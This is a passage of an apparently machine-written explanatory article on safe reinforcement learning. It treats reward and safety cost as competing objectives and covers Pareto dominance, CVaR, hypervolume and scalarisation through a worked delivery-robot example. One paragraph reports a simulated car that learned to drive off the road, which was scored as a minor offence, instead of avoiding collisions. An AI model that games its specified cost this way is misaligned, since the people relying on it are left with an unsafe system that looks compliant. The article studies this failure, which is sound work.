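# Multi-objective policy optimisation for safe reinforcement learning: reward and safety cost as competing objectives

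## Reward, safety cost and how an agent learns

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains an agent to do a task well while causing little harm. The agent may be a robot's controller, the driver of a simulated car or a language model. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that brought more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, called the safety cost, which goes up when something dangerous happens.

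Multi-objective policy optimisation trains an agent to pursue high reward and low safety cost together, which is difficult because improving one often worsens the other. Most research in safe reinforcement learning instead limits cost and maximises reward within that limit. Both approaches use the same underlying methods.

### The decision process and the return

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. At time step t the world is in a state s_t and the agent picks an action a_t. The agent then receives a reward r_t, and the world moves to a new state at random:

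s_{t+1} ~ P( · | s_t, a_t)

Here P gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. For a robot, the state might include its position, speed and sensor readings, and the action might be the force on each motor. The learning algorithm usually has no access to P and has only a record of the agent's actions and what happened after them.

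A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. This randomness lets the agent try different actions in the same state and learn how good each one is. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training means adjusting the network's parameters, written θ.

The score of a policy is its expected return, the reward it earns on average over a whole run, with later rewards counting for less:

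J_r(π) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

E stands for the average over all randomness in the starting state, the policy's choices and the world's responses. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite when a task has no end and favours agents that get results sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.99^15 = 0.86, and after 17 steps 0.84. Safety researchers usually discount cost in the same way, with the drawback that at γ = 0.99 a collision 500 steps in the future counts for less than one percent of a collision now.

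### Critics and the policy gradient

To improve a policy, an algorithm has to work out which actions deserve credit for what followed. A critic does this job. It is a learned estimate, usually a second neural network, of the future reward that follows an action:

Q_r(s, a) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … | s_0 = s, a_0 = a ]

The critic can learn before a run ends. After a single step from state s to state s′, with reward r, the value Q_r(s, a) should equal r + γ Q_r(s′, a′) on average, where a′ is the policy's next action. Training nudges the estimate towards this target.

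The policy gradient then gives the change in the parameters that raises J_r fastest:

∇J_r ∝ E[ ∇ log π(a | s) × Q_r(s, a) ]

The symbol ∇ denotes the slope with respect to each parameter in θ, and the average is over the states and actions that occur under the policy, with earlier ones weighted more heavily. The first factor gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make action a more likely, and the second sets how far to move them in that direction. The formula doesn't require a derivative of the environment's behaviour, so the method works even when P is unknown.

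Suppose a robot at a junction turns left or right with equal probability, and the critic values left at 3 and right at 1. Both values are positive, so each update makes whichever turn the robot tried more likely, and the policy comes to favour left only over many trials, because the updates for left are larger. Algorithms therefore usually subtract the average value of the state, which is 2 here. The difference, called the advantage, is +1 for left and −1 for right, so a single trial of either turn shifts the policy towards left. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged and typically makes gradient estimates less noisy, as *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

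Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) and a critic together. The older alternative weights each action by the total return of the episode, and the tutorial *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) describes its updates as noisy, unstable and slow. A critic reduces the noise, but an inaccurate one consistently pushes the policy in the wrong direction. This matters for safety because a critic that underestimates danger trains the policy to take dangerous actions.

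### The safety cost as a second signal

Alongside the reward, each step now carries a cost c_t, which is zero or positive. Adding up the costs in the same way gives the expected cost of a policy, where lower is better:

J_c(π) = E[ c_0 + γ c_1 + γ² c_2 + … ]

A cost critic, Q_c, estimates the cost that follows an action. Replacing Q_r with Q_c in the policy gradient formula gives the direction of parameter change that raises cost fastest. To reduce cost, an algorithm moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

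The designer chooses what c_t measures, and that choice determines what J_c means. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. By default, its cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, so the total for an episode is the number of unsafe steps. A robot that spends 30 steps in a danger zone accumulates a cost of 30.

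*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) uses a binary failure flag and ends the episode at the first violation. Each episode's total safety cost is therefore 0 or 1, and the undiscounted average across episodes is the probability of failure. In one task, a robotic hand turns an egg, which breaks if the hand presses with more than 20 newtons. The algorithm receives only the flag, not the force. A designer could instead base the safety cost on the force, so that it would rise as the grip tightened, before the egg broke.

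A safety cost that only flags unsafe steps is easy to define, but it gives a critic little to learn from because most steps have zero cost. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) found that on robot navigation tasks with rare costs, the critics underestimated future cost early in training, and the robots exceeded their cost limit in both training and tests.

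Richer cost signals do not always produce better policies. In simulated driving, Li and colleagues tried costs based on measures such as the time left before a collision. Learning sped up at first, but the final policies were worse than those trained with a fixed cost of 10 for any accident or serious traffic violation. When they instead assigned minor offences a lower cost than collisions, the car learned to drive off the road, which counted as a minor offence, but did not learn to avoid the collision. This is a familiar kind of failure, in which a policy does well on the specified cost but remains unsafe. They give no figures for these trials, so the size of the effects is unknown.

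### Two benchmark tasks

Much of the evidence in this field comes from two kinds of simulated task. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym, includes both.

In the velocity tasks, a legged robot earns reward for moving fast but incurs a cost above a speed limit, so the conflict between the two is built into the task. Li and colleagues give the reward as a weighted sum: a bonus for staying upright, plus forward speed, minus a penalty for joint effort. The cost is 1 on every step above the limit and 0 below it. According to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page *Safe Velocity*, the limit is half the top speed the robot reaches after a million steps of training on reward alone. For the hopper, a one-legged robot, the limit is 0.7402. With Li and colleagues' weights, and leaving out the small effort term, a hopper exactly at the limit earns about 1.74 per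 step. At twice the limit, it earns about 2.48 and incurs a cost of 1.

However, "velocity task" can refer to tasks with different cost functions. Ji and colleagues' paper describes the cost as the robot's speed, whereas the documentation uses a flag. Li and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm's published results also used real-time speed. Values of J_c from different papers are comparable only if the cost function is the same.

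The second kind of task is navigation. In its simplest version, a small "point" robot with one control for turning and one for driving has to reach a goal, after which a new goal appears somewhere else. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page gives the reward for each step as

r_t = (D_last − D_now) β

where D_last and D_now are the distances to the goal before and after the step and β is a scale factor. Reaching the goal earns a bonus on top. The first difficulty level with obstacles has eight hazards, and the next has ten hazards and ten fragile vases. Hazards are circles on the ground that do nothing to block the robot, so the fastest way to a goal may run straight through one. The layout changes at the start of every episode, which makes a memorised route useless. Here too the cost varies: Safety Gym's default is a flat charge for being inside a hazard, while *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*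 (2026) describes a charge that grows with how deep the robot has gone in.

Ray and colleagues compared proximal policy optimisation, an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm, with a version that adjusts a penalty on safety cost during training. Across Safety Gym's 18 tasks with obstacles, the penalised version averaged 24 percent of the ordinary version's return and about 25 percent of its cost per step. A better method than these 2019 algorithms might give up less reward, but the results show that learning to do the task well did not by itself make the robots safe.

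### A limit on cost, or cost as an objective

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds a cost and a cost limit d to the ordinary decision process and asks for the best policy that respects the limit:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Under this formulation, a policy whose cost is already below d gains nothing by lowering it further. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety requirements generally have a point past which less cost makes no meaningful difference. Treating cost as an objective removes that point. The score remains a pair, (J_r, J_c), called the vector objective, and every reduction in cost counts as a gain that someone has to weigh against the reward lost.

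People choose the limit d. For the Goal task, *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets it at 25 over an episode of 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues use 10 over 400 steps, each covering 2.5 times as much simulated time. If every unsafe step has a safety cost of 1, both limits allow 1 in 40 steps to be unsafe.

Those figures are undiscounted totals per episode, whereas J_c as defined above is discounted. Li and colleagues convert between the two by multiplying the episode limit by (1 − γ^T) / (T(1 − γ)), where T is the number of steps. For T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the factor is almost exactly 0.1, so an episode limit of 25 becomes a discounted limit of 2.5. The conversion assumes that cost accrues at a steady rate.

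J_c is also an average, so it doesn't show how cost is spread across runs. Without discounting, a limit of 1 allows a delivery robot that has one collision on every trip, but also one that has ten collisions on every tenth trip and none on the others. Ray and colleagues mention stricter variants, such as a cap on the probability that the total cost passes some level, or on the average cost in the worst fraction of runs. The final policy's J_c also leaves out the harm done during training. They recommend measuring that separately, as the average cost per step over the whole of training.

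OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announcement has an example that connects the limit with a price. A self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance, training maximises

J_r − λJ_c

where λ, the cost weight, is the size of the fine. When trips pay well enough, reckless driving can still turn a profit. The constrained approach fixes the acceptable collision rate instead, which is d, and leaves the algorithm to raise the fine until the car complies.

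### Four delivery routes

In an invented example, a delivery robot can take any of four routes through a town, and each route is one policy. J_r is the expected value of the deliveries it completes, and J_c is the expected cost of its near-collisions with pedestrians. Route C has J_r = 10 and J_c = 4.

| Route | Expected return, J_r | Expected cost, J_c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 1 |
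| C | 10 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 2 |

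## The two-part score and when one policy dominates another

Each row of the table gives a route's vector objective (J_r, J_c), so route A scores (4, 0). Because each score has two parts, only some comparisons between routes have a clear answer, and we can't necessarily sort all four from best to worst as we could with a single number per route.

### Weak and strict dominance

A policy π weakly dominates another policy π′ if it is at least as good on both numbers:

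J_r(π) ≥ J_r(π′) and J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π′)

Honari and colleagues use this relation to compare policies. It allows ties, so every policy weakly dominates itself. Strict dominance, or simply dominance, also requires π to be better on at least one of return and cost. Route B dominates route D because both have a return of 5 and B has the lower cost, so someone who wants more deliveries and fewer near-collisions has no reason to choose D.

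Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, say that one point "strongly" dominates another if it is better on every objective. *A Box Decomposition Algorithm to Compute the Hypervolume Indicator* (2015) uses "strictly" for the same thing. B does not dominate D in that sense because their returns are equal.

A policy is weakly Pareto optimal if no other policy beats it on both objectives. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) points out that any policy that is the best on one objective meets this standard, which makes it easy to meet for safety. A robot that stays parked all day scores (0, 0). No policy can have a cost below zero, so the parked robot is weakly Pareto optimal, even though route A dominates it by earning a reward of 4 at the same cost.

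Return and cost both rise from A to B to C, so none of the three dominates another. Dominance is therefore only a partial order. It is transitive (if B dominates D and D dominates a fifth route, B also dominates that route), but it leaves many pairs incomparable. To prefer C to A, someone has to decide that 6 more units of return are worth 4 more units of cost.

Dominance has the advantage of not depending on units. If the designer counted each near-collision as 100 instead of 1, B would still dominate D and the other three routes would still be incomparable. Weights are more sensitive to units. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) warn in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that an objective on a much larger scale can outweigh the others even when its weight is small.

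The Pareto front is the set of score pairs reached by policies that no other policy dominates. For the four routes, it is (4, 0), (5, 1) and (10, 4). A policy on the front can still be dangerous. For example, a route with a return of 11 and a cost of 100 would also be on it. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about treating safety as one more objective, since whether the chosen policy is safe then depends on the preference used to choose it.

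### Randomising between routes

Suppose the robot picks its route at random each morning, taking C with probability 1/4 and A otherwise. Its expected scores are

J_r = 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 4 = 5.5

J_c = 1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × 0 = 1

This mixture has the same cost as B and half a unit more return, so it dominates B. Taking C one time in five gives (5.2, 0.8), which is better than B on both numbers. As the probability of C goes from 0 to 1, the score moves along a straight line from A to C:

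J_r = 4 + 1.5 J_c

At a cost of 1, B's reward is 0.5 below this line. If the robot may randomise, the front is the whole line from A to C and no longer includes B.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) give a similar example in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, with two states, two actions in each and two rewards to maximise. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so there are four such policies. Starting from the first state, their scores are (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (10, 2.5) and (12.5, 2). None of the four dominates another, but a mixture of the second and the fourth reaches (10, 4.5), which dominates the third.

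### Why the scores form a convex set

The delivery robot chooses once per trip, so its average score is easy to work out. Most policies choose at every step, and averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not generally average their scores. The occupancy measure gets around this problem. It records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

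μ_π(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Multiplying these visits by the reward or cost of each one gives the two scores:

J_r(π) = Σ_{s,a} μ_π(s, a) r(s, a)

J_c(π) = Σ_{s,a} μ_π(s, a) c(s, a)

Both are linear in μ, so an occupancy measure halfway between those of two policies has a score halfway between theirs. Some policy must also be able to produce that halfway measure. With finitely many states and actions, a table of non-negative numbers μ(s, a) is an occupancy measure exactly when the visits to every state s′ balance:

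Σ_a μ(s′, a) = Pr(s_0 = s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

The left side counts visits to s′. The right side counts the runs that start there plus discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Because these equations are linear, any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, and a policy that produces it is

π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ_{a′} μ(s, a′)

In each state, this policy chooses each action with probability equal to that action's share of the visits to the state. The achievable score pairs therefore form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Li, Ju and Shroff prove that with discounted scores the set is a convex polytope, which for two objectives is a polygon, and that deterministic policies achieve its corners. Joining neighbouring corners on the front with straight lines gives the whole front.

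Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove a similar result for scores averaged per step over an endless run. They also show that policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state, and they calculate how often to randomise there. Suppose two policies differ only at one junction, where the robot spends 10 percent of its steps under the first policy and 30 percent under the second. To score halfway between them, the robot should follow the first policy on a fraction of its visits equal to

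(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.25

The robot takes three times as long to return to the junction under the first policy, so it needs to choose that policy on only a quarter of its visits to spend half its time on each policy.

According to Lu and colleagues, researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set of scores for stationary policies, which choose actions by a fixed rule based only on the current state, had an irregular shape. That belief made weighted sums look weaker than they are.

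The convexity argument depends on randomness. If only deterministic policies are allowed, the scores are separate points and B is back on the front. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, argue that random choice can be ethically questionable or impossible where people need strong guarantees, as in medical treatment, but may help keep a fleet of cars from all taking the same road. The delivery robot could get the same average without randomness by taking route C on every fourth trip, but this would not make the pedestrians on route C any safer.

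### What an average hides

Suppose that every trip on a given route has the same return and cost, and that each near-collision adds 1 to the cost. Route B has one near-collision on every trip, while the mixture of A and C has four on a quarter of its trips and none on the rest. If all near-collisions are equally bad, the mixture is the better policy, because its average return is higher and its average cost is the same. But if four in one trip are worse than four spread over separate trips, comparing averages can give the wrong answer.

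Two policies can have identical vector objectives and very different risks. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) has a toy problem in which going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right stops both. An agent that goes left five times and then right always earns 5 units of reward and does 5 units of damage. Without discounting, an agent that goes left with probability 5/6 at every step has the same averages, but a sixth of its runs do no damage and about 16 percent do ten units or more.

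The first agent has to keep track of the cost it has incurred. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining cost budget to the state, so that training can aim to keep each run within the limit with probability one. Most guarantees in safe reinforcement learning are weaker. When a paper says that its policies are safe "with high probability", the probability may be over the learning process, and "safe" may mean only that the average cost is within the limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this explicit in its theorem, which states that, with high probability, every policy used during learning has an expected cost within the limit.

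*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measured how far the worst runs depart from the average in Safety-Gymnasium. Each trained policy ran for 100 episodes, and the costs of the ten worst were averaged to give the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 10 percent level. The table gives the results for the point robot on the first Goal level with obstacles, where the limit on average cost was 25 per episode. Lagrangian algorithms adjust a penalty on cost during training, while CPO and FOCOPS solve a constrained problem at each update.

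| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Average cost of worst 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO kept its average cost within the limit, and its worst episodes had a cost more than five times the limit. When policies are compared on reward and average cost, neither CPO nor TRPO-Lagrangian dominates the other, because CPO is safer but earns far less reward. When the cost of the worst episodes is used instead of the average, TRPO-Lagrangian dominates all the others, including CPO. The figures come from only three or four training runs per algorithm, so the small gap between the first two rows may be noise.

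Tetteh and Fleming also tried stricter training methods, some of which penalised the worst episodes directly. On this task, return fell towards zero as the penalties grew, and the worst episodes still had a safety cost above about 130. On two of the speed-limited tasks with legged robots, several methods brought the worst episodes within the cost limit without return collapsing. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a policy can reliably produce safe, well-rewarded runs in those two tasks, whereas such runs are rare in navigation.

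### Comparing whole distributions

A utility function u represents a person's preferences by giving a value to each combination of return and cost. Someone who cares about long-run averages can apply u to the expected return and cost. Someone who cares about the result of a single run should apply u to each possible run and then average the results. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the first approach as standard in the literature.

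Applying a utility function to expected scores can rank policies differently from averaging the utility over runs. For example, the utility u = return − cost² penalises four near-collisions in one trip sixteen times as much as one. Applied to expected scores, it gives the mixture 5.5 − 1 = 4.5 and route B 5 − 1 = 4. Averaged over runs, it gives the mixture only 5.5 − 1/4 × 16 = 1.5, while B still gets 4. With a linear utility such as return − λ × cost, both approaches give the same answer, so no choice of λ can penalise cost more when it is concentrated in a few runs.

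*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who wants a treatment to be both effective and comfortable, and whose utility is the product of the two scores. One treatment has an equal chance of scoring 1 on effectiveness and 0 on comfort, or 0 on effectiveness and 1 on comfort. Another always scores 0.45 on both. The first has a higher average on each score, 0.5 against 0.45, but its product is always 0, while the second's is always 0.2025.

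Their alternative, distributional dominance, compares the chances of bad runs. For any two thresholds x and y, let

F_π(x, y) = Pr(return ≤ x and cost ≥ y)

This is the chance that a run earns no more than x while costing at least y. A policy π distributionally dominates π′ if F_π(x, y) ≤ F_π′(x, y) for every pair of thresholds, and if its distribution of return alone or of cost alone is also strictly better. (For cost alone, this means that no level of cost is more likely to be reached and at least one is less likely.)

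Route B also dominates route D in this sense. The mixture no longer dominates B, because the mixture has a 1/4 chance of earning at most 10 with a cost of at least 4, while B's chance is 0. B does not dominate the mixture either, because B always earns at most 5 with a cost of at least 1, and the mixture never does. The two are incomparable, so B is worth considering again.

Röpke and colleagues prove that a policy which distributionally dominates another also dominates it on averages, so the new test never discards a policy on the Pareto front. They also prove, for two objectives, that the dominating policy has higher expected utility for anyone with a certain kind of risk aversion. This kind requires that an improvement on one objective be worth no more when the other is already good. The patient in the example they use to motivate the theorem doesn't meet this condition, because comfort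 is worth more to that patient when the treatment works.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a more demanding definition. One policy dominates another if their distributions differ and the first has at least as much expected utility under every utility function that never falls when an objective improves. The patient's product is such a function if both scores are non-negative. This definition discards fewer policies, and Cai and colleagues show that the remaining policies include the best ones for various risk-sensitive and safety-constrained goals.

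Keeping more policies makes the final choice harder. On small random problems with five states, Röpke and colleagues found an average of 13 policies that no other policy distributionally dominated, and about 40 percent of these were on the Pareto front. With 15 states, the average was 639, and about 3 percent were on the front. The computation for 15 states took 17 hours on average, even with a cap on the number of candidates the algorithm kept at each step. Removing policies that a mixture of others dominated cut the 639 roughly in half.

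These comparisons also require an estimate of the joint distribution of return and cost, which an ordinary critic does not provide. *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) study how to learn this distribution. One test problem in the second paper has a safe action and a risky action with almost the same averages, (2, 1) and (2.1, 0.9), but different extremes.

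### Hypervolume

Some algorithms produce a set of policies with different trade-offs. Researchers usually compare these sets by hypervolume, the size of the region of score pairs that a set dominates, bounded by a chosen reference point. With two objectives, hypervolume is the area covered by the rectangles between each policy's score and the reference point, counting overlaps once.

For routes A, B and C, take a reference point with a reward of 0 and a cost of 5. The area is easiest to add up in bands of cost, using the best return available at or below each cost:

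| Cost | Best return | Area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 4 (A) | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| 1 to 4 | 5 (B) | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| 4 to 5 | 10 (C) | 1 × 10 = 10 |

The hypervolume is 29. Without B, the best return in the middle band is 4 and the hypervolume falls to 26, so B contributes 3. Route D would contribute nothing, because its rectangle lies inside B's.

Hypervolume is popular partly because it always gives a higher value to a set that dominates another. According to *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013), it is the only common measure that does. But it ignores mixtures of the policies in the set. B adds 3 to the total even though a random choice between A and C dominates it. If every mixture of A and C counted, the area would be 38 with or without B. An algorithm can thus raise its hypervolume by returning many policies along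 the line between two others, even though mixtures of those two already achieve the same scores.

A poorly chosen reference point can also give a high hypervolume to policies that nobody would deploy. A fifth route, through a school playground, might have a return of 30 and a cost of 9. With the reference cost at 5, it adds nothing to the hypervolume. With the reference cost at 10, it adds (30 − 10) × (10 − 9) = 20, almost seven times as much as B does. If the reference reward is too low, useless policies score well. With a reference reward of −10 and a reference cost of 5, the parked robot alone has a hypervolume of 50, while route C alone has 20. If the reference point is set at the lowest return and highest cost that anyone would accept, neither kind of policy adds to the hypervolume.

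## Merging reward and cost into one number

A training algorithm needs a single number to maximise, so it has to combine reward and cost. Any rule for doing this is called scalarisation, and the choice of rule affects which policies training can find. The usual rule is the weighted sum J_r − λJ_c, where λ is the penalty for each unit of cost. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes linear rules as "by far the most popular" for problems with several objectives.

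Weighted sums are popular partly because they need no new learning method. Return and cost are both discounted sums over time, so the merged score is one too:

J_r − λJ_c = E[ (r_0 − λc_0) + γ(r_1 − λc_1) + γ²(r_2 − λc_2) + … ]

A designer can subtract λ times the cost from the reward at every step and then run any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the result.

### A line pushed against the scores

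On a plot with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis, all score pairs with the same weighted sum k lie on the line

J_r = k + λJ_c

The line has slope λ, and raising k moves it upwards. The best policy is the last one the line touches as it rises. When λ is 0, the line is flat and last touches the policy with the highest return. A large λ makes the line steep, so it last touches the policy with the lowest cost.

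For the four delivery routes, the weighted sums are as follows:

| λ | A | B | C | D | Best route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 8 | 4 | C |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | C |
| 1.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 2 | A and C tie |
| 5/3 | 4 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.67 | A |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A |

No value of λ makes route B the best. B does at least as well as A only if 5 − λ ≥ 4, which means λ is at most 1. It does at least as well as C only if 5 − λ ≥ 10 − 4λ, which means λ is at least 5/3. These conditions can't both hold. On the plot, B is below the straight line from A to C, so a rising line always passes B before it passes at least one of the other two.

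The table also shows that a small change in λ can change the route abruptly. If an operator finds the robot too cautious at λ = 1.6 and lowers the weight to 1.4, the robot switches from route A, which has no near-collisions, to route C, which has an expected cost of 4.

Engineers knew about this problem long before deep reinforcement learning. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explained geometrically why weighted sums miss the non-convex parts of a Pareto front.

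### When the dent matters

The dent matters if the robot must commit to one route. If the robot can choose between routes at random, the dent disappears because the set of attainable scores is convex. Lu and colleagues use this convexity to show that every Pareto optimal stochastic policy maximises a weighted sum of the objectives for some weights. Conversely, any policy that maximises a weighted sum with all weights positive is Pareto optimal.

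These results assume that training can choose from all stochastic policies, but a neural network may not be able to represent them all. Many networks for continuous control output a bell curve centred on a single action. A car with such a policy can't pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, because its most likely action would be to drive straight at the obstacle. With such policies, the front may have dents that a richer policy class would fill.

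Even if the front has no dents, a weight may not single out one policy. Suppose the operator wants the mixture that takes route C a quarter of the time and A otherwise, which scores (5.5, 1). At λ = 1.5 this mixture has a weighted sum of 4, but so does every other mixture of A and C, including A or C alone. At any other λ, the best policy is A or C. Lu and colleagues point out that this is normal. Almost every weight leads to a corner of the front, where the policy is deterministic. For the few weights that match an edge, the algorithm returns an arbitrary policy from that edge.

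They solve the problem by adding a bonus for randomness. The bonus is α times the entropy of the policy's choices, a measure that is zero when the policy always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. If the robot has only routes A and C to choose from, the best probability of taking C becomes

p = 1 / (1 + exp((4λ − 6) / α))

Now p changes smoothly with λ. At α = 0.5, a weight of about 1.64 gives the desired mixture, with p at 25 percent. With a smaller bonus, α = 0.01, the weight must be about 1.503, and setting it to 1.51 instead cuts p to 2 percent. A larger bonus makes the weight easier to set, but it also rewards randomness for its own sake. If all four routes are available, then at α = 0.5 and λ = 1.5 the robot takes route B on 15 percent of its trips, even though mixing A and C would be better.

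### The Chebyshev rule

Another approach is to measure how far a policy falls short of an ideal. Let J_r* be the highest attainable return and J_c* the lowest attainable cost, which usually belong to different policies. The Chebyshev rule, also spelled Tchebycheff, gives each objective a positive weight, w_r or w_c, and looks for the policy with the smallest value of

T(π) = max{ w_r (J_r* − J_r(π)), w_c (J_c(π) − J_c*) }

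Only the larger weighted shortfall counts. (The version in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* also adds a tiny constant to both shortfalls.) A smooth form replaces the maximum with

T_μ(π) = μ log[ exp(w_r (J_r* − J_r(π)) / μ) + exp(w_c (J_c(π) − J_c*) / μ) ]

where μ controls the amount of smoothing. For two objectives, T_μ exceeds T by at most μ log 2, or about 0.69μ. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024), which proposed this form, argues that it is much easier to optimise with gradients because it has no kink where the two shortfalls are equal.

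Among the four routes, J_r* is 10 and J_c* is 0. With a reward weight of 1 and a cost weight of 3, the rule selects route B:

| Route | Weighted return shortfall | Weighted excess cost | T | T_μ with μ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6.00 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5.13 |
| C | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12.00 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6.31 |

This works because the policies with T at or below a given value fill a region with a square corner, and that corner fits into a dent where a straight line does not.

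The square corner also means the rule could return a dominated route. If the cost weight is 2 instead of 3, routes B and D both have T = 5, because their returns are equal and the difference in cost doesn't affect the maximum. The rule could then return D, although B dominates it. The smooth form breaks the tie correctly, giving B 5.05 and D 5.31 at μ = 1. But too much smoothing makes the rule behave like a weighted sum. At weights of 1 and 3 with μ = 4, route A scores 6.81 and B scores 6.90, so the rule again ranks A ahead of B. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* proves both points in general. With all weights positive, the ordinary rule can return a policy that is only weakly Pareto optimal. The smooth rule returns only Pareto optimal policies and can reach all of them, but for deterministic policies this holds only if μ is small enough.

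For a robot that may randomise, the Chebyshev rule offers finer control than a weighted sum. With a weight of 1 on reward and 3 on cost, the best policy takes C a third of the time and scores (6, 4/3), which makes both weighted shortfalls equal to 4. Raising the cost weight to 4.5 gives the mixture the operator wanted, (5.5, 1). Each point on the line from A to C is optimal for a different choice of weights.

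The ideal point is a weakness, however, because it depends on policies that nobody intends to use. Suppose the robot could also take a route through the school playground, with a return of 30 and a cost of 9. J_r* rises to 30, and at weights of 1 and 3 the scores become 26 for A, 25 for B, 20 for C and 27 for the playground. The rule now selects C instead of B, although C has four times the cost, because the playground route has raised the value against which every other route's return is measured. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues avoid this by taking the best values only over policies that meet their safety constraints. If the designer excludes any route with a cost above 5, J_r* returns to 10 and the rule selects B again.

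### Safety first, and the worse of two scores

A lexicographic rule ranks the objectives by priority. With safety first, it selects the policy with the highest return among those with the lowest cost. Of the four routes, this is A. Applied strictly, the rule accepts any loss of return for any reduction in cost. If any movement carried even a one-in-a-million chance of a near-collision, the rule would keep the robot parked.

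Slack makes the rule more practical. Wray, Tiomkin and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints*, arrange objectives in a graph, and each link specifies how far the higher-priority objective may fall below its best value in order to improve the next. With a slack of δ on cost, the problem becomes

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) − J_c* ≤ δ

A slack of 1 allows routes A and B, and B has the higher return. With only two objectives, this is a constrained Markov decision process with cost limit d = J_c* + δ. The graph becomes useful with more objectives. In their robot navigation task, for example, a customer can rank reaching a goal, monitoring one room and avoiding another in any order.

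Checking total slack during training is difficult, so Wray and colleagues restrict individual actions instead. In each state, an action may be worse than the best one for the higher-priority objective by at most η = (1 − γ)δ, which keeps the total loss within the slack δ. At γ = 0.99, a total slack of 1 allows a loss of only 0.01 per action. This limit is conservative because it rules out a policy that takes one much worse action and near-best actions everywhere else.

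Max-min rules maximise whichever score is lowest. They suit problems in which all scores have the same units, such as waiting times on different roads. To apply max-min to reward and cost, the designer first has to turn cost into something to maximise, for instance by subtracting it from a baseline b:

maximise min{ J_r, b − J_c }

The choice of baseline then determines which route is selected. Among the four routes, b = 4 selects A, b = 6 selects B and b = 10 selects C, and the problem gives no basis for choosing between these baselines. *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) avoids comparing unlike quantities by applying max-min only to objectives of the same kind and putting a limit on others, such as energy use.

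### Why non-linear rules break step-by-step learning

A critic's training target splits the future into the next step and everything after it. This split works for a weighted sum of reward and cost but not for most non-linear rules, because under those rules how much an extra unit of cost matters depends on how much cost there is at other steps.

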